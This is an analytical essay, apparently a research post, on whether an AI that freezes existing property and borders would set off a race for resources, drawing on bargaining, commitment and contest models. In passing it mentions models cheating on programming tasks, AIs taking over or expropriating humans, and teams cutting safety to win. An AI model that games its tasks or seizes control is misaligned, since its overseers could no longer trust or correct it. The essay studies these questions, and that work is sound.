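| Stronger side's odds | Gamble's worth to the stronger side | Gamble's worth to the weaker side | Gain from a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 9,800 |
| 80% | 1,585 | 6 | 8,409 |
| 90% | 3,981 | 2.5 | 6,016 |
| 95% | 6,310 | 1.6 | 3,688 |
| 99% | 9,120 | 1.1 | 879 |

The gain from a deal shrinks as one side becomes more likely to win, because a deal is insurance against losing and a side that is nearly sure of winning has little need for it. The stronger side would still accept an equal split with up to about a 92 percent chance of winning. With a 99 percent chance, it would insist on at least 91 percent of everything.

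A side that is behind has reason not to wait for its luck to change, because Moorhouse shows that waiting reduces the expected gain from an agreement, whatever the odds are now. Suppose the stronger side's odds are 80 percent, and both sides expect news that is equally likely to move them to 70 or 90 percent. The gain from signing today is 8,409 units. After the news, it would be 9,353 at 70 percent or 6,016 at 90 percent, an average of 7,685. The stronger side may still want to hold out for better terms, but the weaker side can offer it a larger share to sign now, which leaves both better off than waiting.

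With these numbers in MacAskill's comparison, an 80 percent chance of winning is worth as much as a certain 1,585 units, far less than the 8,000 units in 80 percent of the pie.

This depends on how much the two powers dislike risk. If their utility rose with the square root of resources, the gamble would be worth about 2,550 units and the deal would still be clearly better. If they valued every unit equally, the deal would gain them nothing. It would also gain nothing for a government that cares only about its share compared with its rival's, because such a government values half the resources exactly as much as an even chance of all of them, however large the total.

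The example also assumes that the loser is left with almost nothing, which some researchers doubt. James Fearon, another contributor to the volume by Kreps and colleagues, argues that AGI won't make it safe to invade a country with well-organised nuclear forces. To eliminate those forces, an attacker would have to get thousands of untested steps right, while the defender could add decoys, hide weapons and disconnect its systems from outside networks. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, also question whether winning the race would allow complete domination. If nuclear weapons let the loser keep 1,000 units and the winner got 9,000, the gamble would be worth 3,000 units. Washington and Beijing, at least, would then have less fear for a guarantee to calm. It would matter more to countries without nuclear weapons, and for marginal territory that nobody would risk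 a nuclear war over.

### Guaranteed minimums and frozen shares

Moorhouse's deal fixes the shares when the parties sign. In the central case, a boundary-preserving AI would protect whatever each party held when the AI arrived. Both would reassure a frightened state, but only the AI would let a party secure more by acquiring more in the meantime.

Moorhouse's example doesn't consider these rules, but a simple extension of it shows the difference. Suppose one power builds or claims an eleventh unit before the AI arrives, without taking it from its rival or changing anyone's odds of winning. The table gives the number of guaranteed units that each arrangement is worth to that power.

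| Arrangement | Worth with 10 units | Worth with 11 units | Reward for the extra unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guarantee | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Loser keeps a fixed minimum of 1,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 | 0 |
| Loser keeps what it held at arrival | 316 | 331 | 15 |
| Fixed half each | 5,000 | 5,000 | 0 |
| Shares proportional to holdings at arrival | 5,000 | 5,238 | 238 |

A fixed minimum of 1,000 units removes most of the fear, reassuring every state as nuclear weapons might reassure a few. A fixed half is better still, and neither guarantee adds a reason to acquire anything. If shares instead depend on what each party holds when the superintelligence arrives, the parties are just as safe, but an extra unit now brings 238 later. This creates the contest described in the formal models of a rush, and the reassurance does nothing to stop it.

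The third arrangement is the closest to a bare promise to protect existing boundaries. It is only slightly better than no guarantee, because today's 10 units are so little compared with 10,000. It also makes acquisition more attractive. Without a guarantee, a loser ends up with 1 unit however much it once had, but with one, it keeps whatever it acquired in time. Holdings therefore become insurance, which the cautious states that most want reassurance would also value most.

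The calming view is more plausible when the guarantee is generous and late acquisitions can't change it. Late acquisitions would make no difference under most benefit-sharing proposals. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) considers giving states equal shares, distributing resources per person, and giving the poorest countries more or giving it to them sooner. A government couldn't raise its share under any of these rules by buying a copper mine. A promise to respect national sovereignty would reward a late purchase of shares in a foreign company only if it covered foreign investments, but it might reward a late annexation if the guarantor accepted borders as they stood when the guarantee took effect.

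Even a deal with fixed shares leaves room to compete over its terms. At even odds, the two powers in Moorhouse's example would accept any split that gave each between 1 and 99 percent. Under Nash's bargaining rule, with the gamble as the disagreement point, each would get half. If one raised its odds to 60 percent before signing, the same rule would give it about 59 percent of the total. Anything that improved its odds, such as chips or power stations, would therefore be worth acquiring during the talks. Signing early would end this competition sooner, a reason for haste that Moorhouse doesn't give. A freeze dated to the AI's arrival would let the competition continue until then.

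### Why a rival would believe the promise

The leading country makes its promise while it is vulnerable but must keep that promise after it no longer is. Patell and Guest see two difficulties with this. A penalty that looks enormous today may be trivial to a country whose economy AI has multiplied. And the people in charge may be replaced, or may change their minds when dominance becomes possible.

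Patell and Guest examine the problem with a signalling game. State A will soon have a decisive strategic advantage. It is either restrained or aggressive, and State B can't tell which. State B has to decide whether to start a preventive war before A gets there. Let $V_D$ be what an aggressive A would gain from exploiting its advantage, and $m$ the penalty for breaking a promise not to. An aggressive A keeps the promise only if

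$$m \geq V_D$$

A restrained state can't prove its restraint by making sacrifices in advance, because an aggressive state would make the same sacrifices to look restrained. Both want to avoid a preventive war, and the aggressive state wants this more because it would also get to dominate everyone later.

If the powers valued resources as Moorhouse assumes, the temptation to cheat would be modest. A power that already had 5,000 units could at most double its holdings by seizing the rest, and a penalty that destroyed half of what it then owned would cancel the gain. But a government that wants dominance for its own sake wouldn't reason this way, and State B can't be sure which kind of government it faces.

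Moorhouse discusses three ways to enforce a deal, none of which relies on the leader's goodwill:

- The powers could grow in step, so that neither ever gets far enough ahead to win by cheating once. If one grows too fast or grabs too large a share of resources, the other retaliates.
- Each could hand some authority to AI systems that carry out the deal against the wishes of the government that built them. They might retaliate against a violation by the other side, or damage their own side if it broke the terms.
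- The two could jointly build an impartial military under the control of AI systems bound to enforce the deal.

Balanced growth bears most directly on the resource race, because under it rapid acquisition itself counts as a breach. But it can work only if each side can see what the other has and cares enough about the future, and if no single violation can be decisive. Moorhouse worries that a country could secretly amass the technology it needed to break away. AI systems that bind their own government have a similar weakness, because a rival would have to verify that they do what the government says.

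The jointly built enforcer resembles the armed compromise that Finnveden and colleagues describe, and a boundary-preserving superintelligence would be an especially powerful version of it. In the past, an enforcer strong enough to be credible would have been the most valuable thing in the world to capture. But Moorhouse thinks AI systems could in principle be tamper-proof and easy to verify, and is on balance hopeful that some mixture of these methods would work. One reader of the forum summary, *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*, proposed that the two countries build one superintelligence together, which would remove the need for a separate enforcer. Another replied that countries able to cooperate that closely should agree not to build superintelligence until there was broad agreement on how to make it safe.

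Patell and Guest are less confident about controlling what AI systems do. They consider writing respect for sovereignty into model specifications, the documents that set out how developers want their systems to behave. This might help a little as a public signal, but a guarantee would require every capable American system to refuse to help violate another country's sovereignty, and nobody yet knows how to make refusals fully reliable. Rivals would also have to confirm that the systems they knew about would refuse and that no secret ones existed. Even then, a system that refused to attack anyone might invent something its owners could use in an attack, or help build a successor without the restriction.

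One of their more speculative ideas is an escrow, in which the United States would keep many AI chips in a country it didn't control. American companies could still use the chips remotely, but the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its promise.

Patell and Guest conclude that the United States would find it hard to make its restraint credible to rivals who are certain it will gain a decisive advantage. Credible restraint is more feasible if rivals are unsure whether such an advantage is possible, whether the United States will gain it, and whether the United States would use it against them. A little reassurance may then be enough to keep them from starting a war.

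This doesn't carry over well to the resource race. A war either starts or it doesn't, so a small change in confidence can prevent one. But a government can acquire holdings little by little, and if it only half believed the guarantee, it would still be partly afraid. It would also have some reason to bring more inside its boundary in case the guarantee turned out to be real. A doubtful guarantee could therefore lead to more acquisition than no guarantee.

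### Sharing the benefits, and its critics

Dennis and colleagues agree with MacAskill that sharing AI's benefits could weaken the motive to race by making losing less harmful, and add that a dominant United States might offer its competitors restricted sharing to reassure them that their basic economic and security interests were safe. But they warn that sharing the technology itself could narrow the gap between the leader and the rest, drawing in states that would otherwise have stayed out of the race. Sharing money carries less of this risk, but governments have a poor record of doing it. The United Nations asks rich countries to spend 0.7 percent of national income on foreign aid, and in 2023 only five of 31 OECD countries exceeded that, so poorer countries would have good reason to doubt a much larger promise.

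*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda, lists only "soft" commitments to share benefits among its ways to reduce races between nations, arguing that hard commitments are probably technically infeasible. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, are more optimistic about self-enforcing pacts, in which the leader shares some discoveries and the laggard gives up one kind of technology. But when the rewards of being first are high, such a pact is possible in their model only if the gap between the rivals is of certain sizes.

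A commentary from LawAI, a legal research institute, argues for sharing the most advanced models. Software can be copied without limit, so if the leader gave its model to the laggard, the laggard would catch up at once and the leader would still have the model. This is a good argument about models, but it doesn't extend to most holdings, because two countries can't both own the same hectare of farmland or use the same chip at full capacity. Sharing models might even shift competition towards the land, energy and chips that remained scarce.

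The most detailed recent plan for an agreement is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario published in 2026 as a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to Rodriguez and Cox's introduction to an 80,000 Hours video about the scenario, the two governments make a verified deal to ban runaway AI self-improvement, then spend a decade working cautiously on alignment and spreading the technology's power widely.

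Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that verification doesn't settle how much power each side ends up with. The plan attracts China by giving it access to algorithms, time to catch up and eventually a place near the frontier, which are the concessions Washington is least likely to accept. A deal that kept a decisive American lead would look to Beijing like containment. Moorhouse's surplus is large because both powers would be content with a fortune, but Friedman doubts that either would be content if the other's fortune was bigger. However, CNAS (2026), an American think tank, reports that prospects for talks on AI have improved since the two countries' leaders discussed it in Beijing in May 2026.

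A ten-year delay would not by itself discourage a resource race. If people expected the AI to protect whatever they held in 2040, they would have an extra decade to acquire more. The AI Futures Project doesn't propose such a rule, but anyone who added one to its timetable would have to choose the baseline date carefully.

Some private owners could calm their own fears without a treaty. Moorhouse gives the example of Annie and Bob, who will each have either 100 units or 10, with equal chances, depending on how much wealth AI creates. Bob dislikes risk, but Annie doesn't mind it. Bob agrees to pay Annie 30 units if the total turns out large, and Annie agrees to pay Bob 8 if it turns out small. The deal improves Bob's prospects from the equivalent of 31.6 guaranteed units to 35.5, and Annie's from 55 to 66. Someone in Bob's position could buy this insurance instead of hoarding assets. But courts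 in most common-law countries won't enforce a promise to hand over income from a windfall that may never come, so the market for such insurance hardly exists for now.

### When a temporary deal expires

Several of these writers want early agreements to be temporary, because people will understand the situation better later. MacAskill recommends expiry dates for major new laws and institutions, and cites Intelsat, the international satellite network. Its founders began with interim agreements, which helped bring in countries other than the United States, and started negotiating permanent ones after five years. Moorhouse suggests that a first deal between great powers might cover only the resources likely to be useful within about 20 years, with a commitment to renegotiate near the end of that period. The review clause in the Antarctic Treaty is Moorhouse's precedent for this.

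Moorhouse concedes that a deal that comes up for renewal has a drawback. Whoever is stronger at renewal will get better terms, so the parties lose much of the insurance that made the deal attractive. As the date approaches, both may race for the strongest bargaining position, and the original deal might then break down.

The same problem would affect Dalrymple's plan for an AI that protects boundaries for perhaps a few decades. While the protection lasted, anyone could still build power stations, buy land and develop whatever the rules left open. If people expected the next settlement to reflect what each party held at the end, they would have years to prepare for a second baseline date. Fixing the next settlement's shares at the outset could avoid this, but it would give up some of the flexibility that was the reason for making the first deal temporary.

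## The view that holdings at arrival would count for little

Buying ahead of a freeze makes sense only if owning more when the superintelligence arrives leaves you better off afterwards. It might not, because people might not honour old claims or new wealth might dwarf them. You can accept either reason without the other, and they have different consequences for a rush.

### Whether anyone would honour old property

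You own a factory if your name is in a register and the state will send the police when somebody else moves in. That works because nobody on the state's territory is stronger than the state, but a superintelligence might be. If it wanted the factory, it could take it or talk the owner into signing a contract that any court would uphold. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI for decades, compares a human property claim in that situation to writing "I OWN YOU" on an index card and waving it at the sea. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the remark in *Dos Capital* and calls it unwise to expect today's property rights to survive indefinitely. In Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*, the technology analyst Ben Thompson finds it odd to imagine an AI with such fantastic abilities still being subject to the property law of 2025.

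Holdings at arrival could count for little even if the AI weren't hostile. A chief executive who had secretly made the AI personally loyal would be unlikely to resign just because the board had a legal right to demand it. And an AI that wanted the best for everyone would have no obvious reason to preserve the distribution of wealth that happened to exist when it arrived.

The argument is a reason to think that a boundary-preserving AI of the extended kind is less likely. Someone has to choose that design, get it right, and keep control away from people who would rather have the property for themselves. The argument can't show that such an AI would fail to protect property, because the extended version protects it by definition.

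The usual answer is that AI systems will do roughly what their developers tell them. A superintelligence whose model specification required it to serve its users and obey national law would enforce existing property law. An executive who wanted something else would have to put it in the specification, which is public, or conspire with the people who train and test the models. Scott Alexander adds, in Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, that developers are unlikely to let an AI equalize everyone's wealth on its own moral judgment, because a company or government will always prefer an AI that obeys it.

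This relies on the strong assumption that training works. Models still sometimes cheat on programming tasks although their developers don't want them to, and a document written for a helpful assistant may give little guidance on what an AI should do once it could take over. Whoever can amend the specification can also amend the part about property. The answer shows that ownership could survive, mostly because few people would be able to abolish it, but it doesn't show that this is likely, and Alexander himself doesn't seem to think it is. In Astral Codex Ten's *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*, he describes the futures in which a few oligarchs capture everything as a "tiny shoreline" between human extinction and plenty for all.

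An AI that obeys the law also wouldn't necessarily freeze holdings, because the law can change. Alexander thinks it pretty likely that governments would stay in charge and that voters would tax immortal, idle billionaires more heavily than they tax the rich now. Whether a freeze would prevent this depends on whether taxation counts as taking. Neyman's night watchman leaves ordinary crime to national police and would presumably leave taxes to national parliaments. A billionaire's fortune would then be protected from foreign armies but could still be taxed at home, while no one could tax a state. Governments would therefore have more reason than private owners to acquire resources before the AI arrives.

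### AIs with property of their own

AIs might also respect property for their own reasons, as Guive Assadi argues in *The case for AI property rights*. Assadi is chief of staff at Mechanize, a company that sells training environments to AI laboratories.

Assadi starts with Alaska, where everything that doesn't belong to the federal government is worth roughly a trillion dollars. The other 49 states could amend the constitution, strip Alaskans of their rights and win any war that followed. Assadi thinks they don't do it mainly because everyone else would start to wonder who was next, and people who expect to lose what they have stop working and investing. After 1917 the Bolsheviks took over Russia's factories and requisitioned its grain, and industrial output fell by about 80 percent. (A civil war was going on at the same time, so expropriation can't explain all of that.)

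AIs that owned things would face the same calculation. If some AIs robbed humans, all of them would learn that the strong may rob the weak, and most would be weaker than someone else. Assadi therefore wants AIs with lasting goals to have the right to earn wages, hold property and make contracts, so that they'd have something to lose.

Daniel Filan, who interviewed Assadi for AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, wasn't convinced that this would protect people who produce nothing. The AIs could agree to rob only the useless, so an AI that still worked would have nothing to fear. Assadi replied that every AI can expect to become useless when better ones appear, and will want to keep its savings when that happens. His argument works only if AI progress continues long after humans have dropped out of the economy and older AIs can't upgrade themselves. Filan thought upgrading would be much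 easier for AIs than for people.

Assadi names three cases in which the argument would fail:

- A single AI that had outgrown everyone else would have nobody left to alarm.
- AIs that coordinated almost perfectly wouldn't need general property rights to keep the peace among themselves.
- AIs might settle on a rule that protects only AIs. Assadi considers expropriation likelier if a powerful society of AIs meets human society suddenly, and gives the example of Tasmania, where British settlers dispossessed the entire native population in the 19th century.

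Assadi thinks gradual integration is more likely. Around the start of 2026, Assadi estimated a 5 to 10 percent chance of a software intelligence explosion, in which AIs rapidly improve their own software on a fixed stock of chips, but described the data behind such estimates as extremely noisy.

The first exception is a serious problem here, because it describes the kind of AI that could impose a freeze. A system strong enough to stop every state from invading its neighbours is strong enough to take everything, and the fear of being next wouldn't restrain it. Its respect for property would have to come from its design. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* likewise treats property enforcement in space as something people would have to arrange, perhaps by setting conditions for every probe that leaves to colonise other stars. Assadi's argument works better for a world of many AIs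 with comparable power, but nobody in that world could guarantee a freeze, and ownership would last only as long as enough of the AIs found it useful.

Owners might not keep much even if a superintelligence protected existing boundaries. Mowshowitz points out that AIs with the right to own things would be the best investors, so they could end up with nearly all the capital without taking anyone's property.

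### Factories and landed estates

*Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024) uses the history of landowners to argue that human owners would lose their position in an AI economy even if nobody stole from them. Before the Industrial Revolution, a small landed class in most societies held nearly all the productive wealth and ran the government. Factories, canals and railways needed a great deal of investment, and this class had the money. Yet within 100 to 200 years landowners had become a minor force at best, and in many countries this happened peacefully.

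Part of the explanation is that the new capital was unlike the old, so knowing about farmland didn't help anyone judge a steel mill. Spreading money across the whole economy wouldn't have solved this, because most of the growth was in new firms. Many of those started with a small loan and expanded out of their own profits, so outsiders never had a chance to buy in. Landlords also lost the ability to charge for everything their land made possible. They knew what a field could yield and could set a farmer's rent to take almost all of the surplus, but they didn't know what the same site was worth to a factory owner, who kept whatever it was worth beyond the rent.

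If newcomers capture some of the growth in every round, the original owners' share keeps shrinking. The essay puts this very strongly and says that holding on to a growing economy is close to mathematically impossible unless incumbents capture 100 percent of the new value. That is true only in the very long run. Suppose total wealth doubles in each round and owners capture a fraction $c$ of the growth on their capital. Their share of the total is then multiplied each time by

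$$\frac{1+c}{2}$$

If incumbents capture half of the growth, ten doublings make them 58 times richer but leave them with only about 6 percent of an economy roughly a thousand times larger. If they capture 99 percent, they still have 95 percent of everything after ten doublings, and their share would take 138 doublings to fall to half. The outcome therefore depends heavily on how much of the growth they capture. The essay's guess is that incumbents today capture less than half of new value, but it offers no measurement.

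One reader of the forum version of *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* objected that the heirs of European nobles are still very rich on average. Others replied that this counts only the families that survived, and that nobles made up about 2 percent of Europe's population in the 18th century, far more than the few who live off their estates now. A better objection is that the landowners lost out because they knew less than the industrialists, and today's owners might not have that handicap. With completely loyal AI advisers as capable as any competitor, they could find and judge the new firms, start some themselves, and probably keep most of their share. Both this and a freeze require a way to make AIs reliably loyal.

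Dilution shrinks all the old owners' holdings by the same proportion. In the calculation above, someone who starts with twice as much as a rival also ends with twice as much, so they still have a reason to compete, though for a smaller prize. In the earlier example of two actors with 50 units each, a rush began only if the prize was worth more than 200. If the prize was 1,000 and newcomers took all but 6 percent of it, the remaining 60 would be too little to start a rush. A prize of 10,000 would leave 600, which would be enough.

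### Whether starting shares would persist

Some writers expect the reverse, that early wealth would matter more than it ever has. Alexander summarises this case, which comes from the blog No Set Gauge, before disputing it. At present, people without money can get rich by founding a company. If AIs did all the work, including the work of founding companies, that route would close. Everyone would also have about equally good AI investment advice and would therefore earn about the same return $r$. If person $i$ starts with wealth $w_i$ out of a total $W$ and everyone reinvests, that person's share at time $t$ is

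$$\frac{w_i e^{rt}}{W e^{rt}}=\frac{w_i}{W}$$

The return cancels out when holdings are compared, so nobody's relative wealth changes, however fast the economy grows. Money would also buy more than it does now. A brilliant researcher can work for only one company at a time and may not want to work for yours, but anyone with enough chips could run copies of a brilliant AI.

Alexander gives eight reasons to doubt that holdings at arrival would count for much, including extinction, taxes and the possibility that there will be little left worth buying. Large fortunes also shrink when heirs divide them, and artificial wombs could let a billionaire have thousands of heirs, though Alexander doubts that enough billionaires would want this to make a difference. Another reason is that very high early returns could give people who started with nothing a second chance. If returns were around a thousandfold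 a year, somebody who saved half of a $50,000 basic income would have $25 million a year later. But such returns also seem to me a strong reason to hurry, because a dollar invested a year earlier would count for as much as a thousand dollars invested later.

The economist Philip Trammell and the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel give the fullest version of the case for persistence in *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025). They start from the French economist Thomas Piketty's 2013 argument that inequality tends to keep growing because the rich save more and earn higher returns. They think Piketty was wrong about the past, because capital has needed workers to be useful. When the rich accumulated more capital, each machine earned less and wages rose. Full automation would remove this check on inequality.

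Economists measure how easily machines can replace workers with the elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$. In the standard model, if $K$ is capital and $L$ is labour,

$$\frac{\text{income of capital}}{\text{income of labour}}\;\propto\;\left(\frac{K}{L}\right)^{(\sigma-1)/\sigma}$$

With $\sigma=0.5$, doubling the capital per worker halves this ratio. With $\sigma=2$, the same doubling raises it by 41 percent, and further accumulation pushes capital's share of income towards 100 percent. Most estimates for the past put $\sigma$ below 1. Trammell and Patel expect AI to lift it above 1.

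After that, they write, nearly everything would eventually belong to those among the richest at the transition who saved the most and invested for long-run growth. Starting wealth would matter partly because the rich have access to better investments. The share of American corporate capital in private firms, which most people can't invest in, rose from 8 percent in 2000 to 19 percent.

But the emphasis on saving weakens the case for a rush. Suppose two owners both earn 10 percent a year. One reinvests everything, and the other spends a fifth of the income. If the saver starts with a tenth as much, he is ahead after about 125 years. If both earn 100 percent a year, it takes 22 years. So unless the rich earn higher returns, someone who cares about the distant future could do more by committing to save than by grabbing assets before the AI arrives.

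The economist Brian Albrecht challenges the claim that labour's share will fall to zero in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (Economic Forces, 2026). For that to happen, either machines must be perfect substitutes for people in every task, or the return on capital must always stay high enough to attract savings, however much capital there is. Capital's share could instead rise to 60 or 70 percent and stop there. Albrecht also points out that fast progress makes existing machines obsolete. Trammell and Patel cite an estimate that graphics chips lose 30 percent of their value each year. At that rate, chips keep only 17 percent of their value after five years, so hoarding them is a poor way to prepare for an arrival date that nobody knows.

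In a comment on the essay, Jan Kulveit says he thinks it is about the wrong owners. He expects that AIs would understand the new forms of capital most easily, so they would come to own them and the human share would fall to roughly zero. Trammell and Patel implicitly assume that AIs stay property. If they are right, a company founded by an AI belongs to whoever owns the AI, and there is no equivalent of the newcomers who overtook the landlords. If AIs own themselves, they are the newcomers. Assadi's proposal would therefore make old holdings less likely to be stolen but more likely to be diluted.

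Old wealth could also carry over through trade, even if everyone got an equal share of the new resources. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* ends with people selling claims on distant galaxies for assets on Earth. *Contra AI 2040 on Permanent Inequality* objects that this would turn one decade's wealth into permanent control of most resources. The post compares it to Russia after the Soviet Union, where ordinary people received shares in state companies and sold them cheaply, and a few owners took control within a decade. It suggests banning the sale of such claims. If the new resources were far larger than the old, earthly assets shouldn't buy much of them at a fair price, but the Russian case suggests that poor or badly informed sellers may get less than that.

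People who agree that early wealth would persist could still buy quite different things, because some holdings may be better to have than others. Trammell and Patel think an ordinary house is almost uniquely unsuited to an automated economy. They estimate that about 5 percent of world income goes to natural resources, and they expect that share to stay low for a long time. Alexander expects anything that can't be reproduced, such as land on Earth and original works of art, to rise greatly in value.

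### Why people might buy anyway

A rush for resources would take place before the AI arrives, so it would depend on whether people expected holdings to count, rather than on whether they later did. If two states spend heavily on securing minerals because they expect the AI to freeze existing holdings, the money is gone even if the AI later ignores every claim.

They also don't have to be confident. Let $c$ be the price of an asset and $u$ what it is worth in ordinary use. Let $G$ be the extra gain if holdings at arrival turn out to count, and $q$ the probability that they do. Somebody who cares only about the average outcome buys if

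$$qG > c-u$$

Suppose the asset costs 100 and the extra gain would be 1,000.

| Value in ordinary use | Net cost of buying | Chance needed to justify it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10% |
| 50 | 50 | 5% |
| 95 | 5 | 0.5% |

Suppose a buyer thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the AI arrives in time, a 20 percent chance that it protects property if it arrives, and a 10 percent chance that old holdings still matter if it protects them. The combined probability is 1 percent, so the expected extra gain is 10. This buyer accepts most of what the sceptics say but still buys the third asset, which might be a power station that nearly pays for itself, and doesn't buy the other two. A small probability has the most influence on purchases that people were already close to making, and those will also be the hardest to recognise as part of a rush.

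A low enough probability does stop the purchase. If the chance of protection is 2 percent instead of 20, the expected gain falls to 1 and the buyer does not buy the power station either. $G$ may also be smaller than assumed, because in a world with that much wealth, an extra 1,000 may mean very little to a person who already has plenty. Alexander tells readers who worry about missing out that their worst case is owning a terraformed moon in someone else's galaxy. A government that cares about its share compared with a rival's would find this less comforting.

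The two sceptical arguments also affect $u$ differently. If people think new wealth will dwarf the old, a farm is still worth what it earns until then. But if they think an AI may confiscate everything, long-lived assets become less attractive today. A property that yields 5 a year is worth 100 at a discount rate of 5 percent. With a 5 percent chance each year of losing it for good, it is worth only about half that. People who fully believed that a superintelligence would ignore ownership would have reason to accumulate less and spend more. Assadi describes the same reaction in people who fear expropriation.

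Even someone who doesn't believe in a freeze might join the race for resources. If enough other people believe in one, the price of land and other scarce assets will rise, and a sceptic who predicts this can buy early and sell to the believers before the AI arrives.

What people say about the future is therefore part of the problem. *Contra AI 2040 on Permanent Inequality* warns that if people come to think that "the music stops at AGI and you keep whatever you're holding", it becomes rational for them to grab what they can and to fight safety measures that would delay the payoff. The post cites online jokes about escaping a "permanent underclass" as an early sign. Alexander thinks those who take the jokes seriously are mostly well-off people in Silicon Valley. They are few, but some have money to invest. A government that intended to tax or redistribute after the AI arrived could weaken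 the incentive by committing to do so in advance, but only if buyers believed it would still be able to collect.

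## Whether a freeze would raise or lower the stakes of building AI first

Most people could prepare for a freeze only by acquiring assets, but a few governments and companies could also try to build the superintelligence themselves. How hard they tried would depend on how much better off the winner would be than the losers, and a freeze could make that difference smaller or larger.

### The gap between winning and losing

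Suppose two sides are competing to build the AI. The winner ends up with $W$ and the loser with $L$, and each side's chance of winning equals its share of the total effort. A side that spends $e_1$ while its rival spends $e_2$ can expect

$$L+(W-L)\,\frac{e_1}{e_1+e_2}-e_1$$

This is Corchón's contest with the gap as the prize, so two equally able rivals each stop at

$$e=\frac{W-L}{4}$$

which is a quarter of the gap.

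If the winner gets 100 and the loser gets nothing, each side spends 25 and has 25 left on average. If a freeze requires the winner to leave the loser's holdings alone, and the payoffs become 60 and 40, each side spends 5 and has 45 left on average. Sovereignty guarantees and the deal Moorhouse describes would make the AI race less intense in the same way.

In this model, adding the same amount to both payoffs, say 1,000, doesn't change how much the two sides spend. General abundance would make the race less intense only if they valued extra wealth less as they got richer.

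### Who writes the AI's instructions

The figures of 60 and 40 depend on the freeze treating the winner like everyone else. But the winner would have built the AI and probably written its instructions, including the baseline date and any exceptions.

Suppose two countries will share future wealth in proportion to their holdings on a chosen date. One held 60 percent of the total in 2025 and will hold 40 percent in 2035. If a treaty fixed either date, winning the AI race wouldn't change either country's share. If the winner picks the date, each country gets 60 percent of future wealth by winning and 40 percent by losing, so each will spend the equivalent of 5 percent of that wealth on the race. An exception to the freeze that moved another 10 percentage points from the loser to the winner would double that spending.

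Eliezer Yudkowsky saw the general problem long before anyone proposed a boundary-preserving AI. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky 2004) suggests that the first superintelligence should work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be, and then act where those wishes agree. Yudkowsky calls its starting instructions the initial dynamic. They are meant to be provisional, since humanity's considered wishes might replace them. One of his design rules is to avoid "creating a motive for modern-day humans to fight over the initial dynamic".

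To follow the rule, Yudkowsky would listen to advice about what the AI should do, but first delete the adviser's own name from it. Someone who thinks he should own the world would then have to recommend a general policy, and he is unlikely to recommend giving the world to whoever asks for it. The instructions also wouldn't settle whether France or Germany gets Alsace-Lorraine, and Yudkowsky leaves open whether humanity will keep private property. He says he doesn't know whether several careful AI projects that all tried to follow the rule would still find something to fight over.

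An AI that protects territory and property has to settle these questions soon, because it can't defend a border without knowing where the border is. A freeze in 1900 would have given Alsace-Lorraine to Germany, one in 1930 to France, and one in 1942 to Germany again. An instruction to protect whatever each party held on a certain date doesn't name anybody, but anyone can work out from a map whom it favours. Removing names from the instruction is therefore not enough to remove the motive to fight.

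It would help if the parties agreed on a date before they knew which side would win, much as in Critch's last test for boundaries. The AI could also prevent violence from the first day and leave disputed ownership to a later process. People would then have less reason to fight over its starting instructions, but they would still want to possess the disputed things when that process began.

Yudkowsky also rejects starting with an AI that gives each individual their own wish, because the programmers would have to get the rules for how individuals affect each other exactly right the first time. Humanity could later move from a collective procedure to an individual one, but not back. A permanent freeze would carry the same risk because nobody could revise it. It would also matter more who wrote the instructions than if they could be changed later.

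### What the builder could do before the freeze

Even if everyone accepted a baseline date, the winner might have time to use its AI before then. A laboratory could have systems that design factories, trade and find minerals better than anyone else's for months before it had one capable of guarding every border. In the table's hypothetical case, two sides start with equal holdings. The builder doubles its holdings a certain number of times before the freeze while the loser's stay the same, and the two then share 100 in proportion to their holdings.

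| Doublings before the freeze | Winner gets | Loser gets | Each side spends on the AI race |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| 1 | 67 | 33 | 8 |
| 2 | 80 | 20 | 15 |
| 3 | 89 | 11 | 19 |
| 4 | 94 | 6 | 22 |

After four doublings, the freeze does very little to calm the race. The builder could have bought everything from willing sellers without breaking any promise. An earlier baseline date would solve this if people believed it would hold.

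The AI would be a holding, probably the most valuable one. Suppose 70 percent of later income goes to whoever owns the AI, and the two sides split the rest evenly. The winner gets 85 percent and the loser 15, so each spends the equivalent of 17.5 percent on the race, although nobody loses anything they owned before. In Maresca's model every household gets some of the AI labour, but here one side gets all of it. The freeze would also protect the builder's ownership of the AI against anyone who might copy or confiscate it. A company that now fears nationalisation could gain more from this protection than a state would.

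So a freeze narrows the gap most reliably if the parties own the AI jointly, or if its owner can't earn much from it. A rule that only forbids taking other people's property preserves most of the advantage of being first.

### Cutting corners to win

In an AI race, the sides can compete by being less careful as well as by spending more. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) built an early model of this in *Racing to the Precipice*. Each of $n$ teams has a capability between 0 and $\mu$, with every value equally likely, and chooses a safety level $s$ between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI then works with probability $s$ and otherwise causes a disaster.

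A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at $1-e$, where $e$ is the team's enmity. At $e=0$ the team doesn't mind who wins, and at $e=1$ it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Enmity is therefore the gap between winning and losing as a fraction of the value of winning, with disaster set at zero. If winning pays 100 and losing pays 0, enmity is 1. If winning pays 60 and losing pays 40, enmity is one third, because the loser gets two thirds of what the winner gets.

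Suppose that no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. If a team cuts its safety slightly, its chance of winning rises by the size of the cut divided by $\mu$, and winning instead of losing is worth $se$. But with probability $1/n$ it would have won anyway, and in that case it has only made its own AI more dangerous. The two effects balance at

$$s=\frac{\mu}{en}$$

or at full safety, if this comes to more than 1. For two teams and $\mu=1$, the risk of disaster is 50 percent when enmity is 1 and zero when enmity is one half or less.

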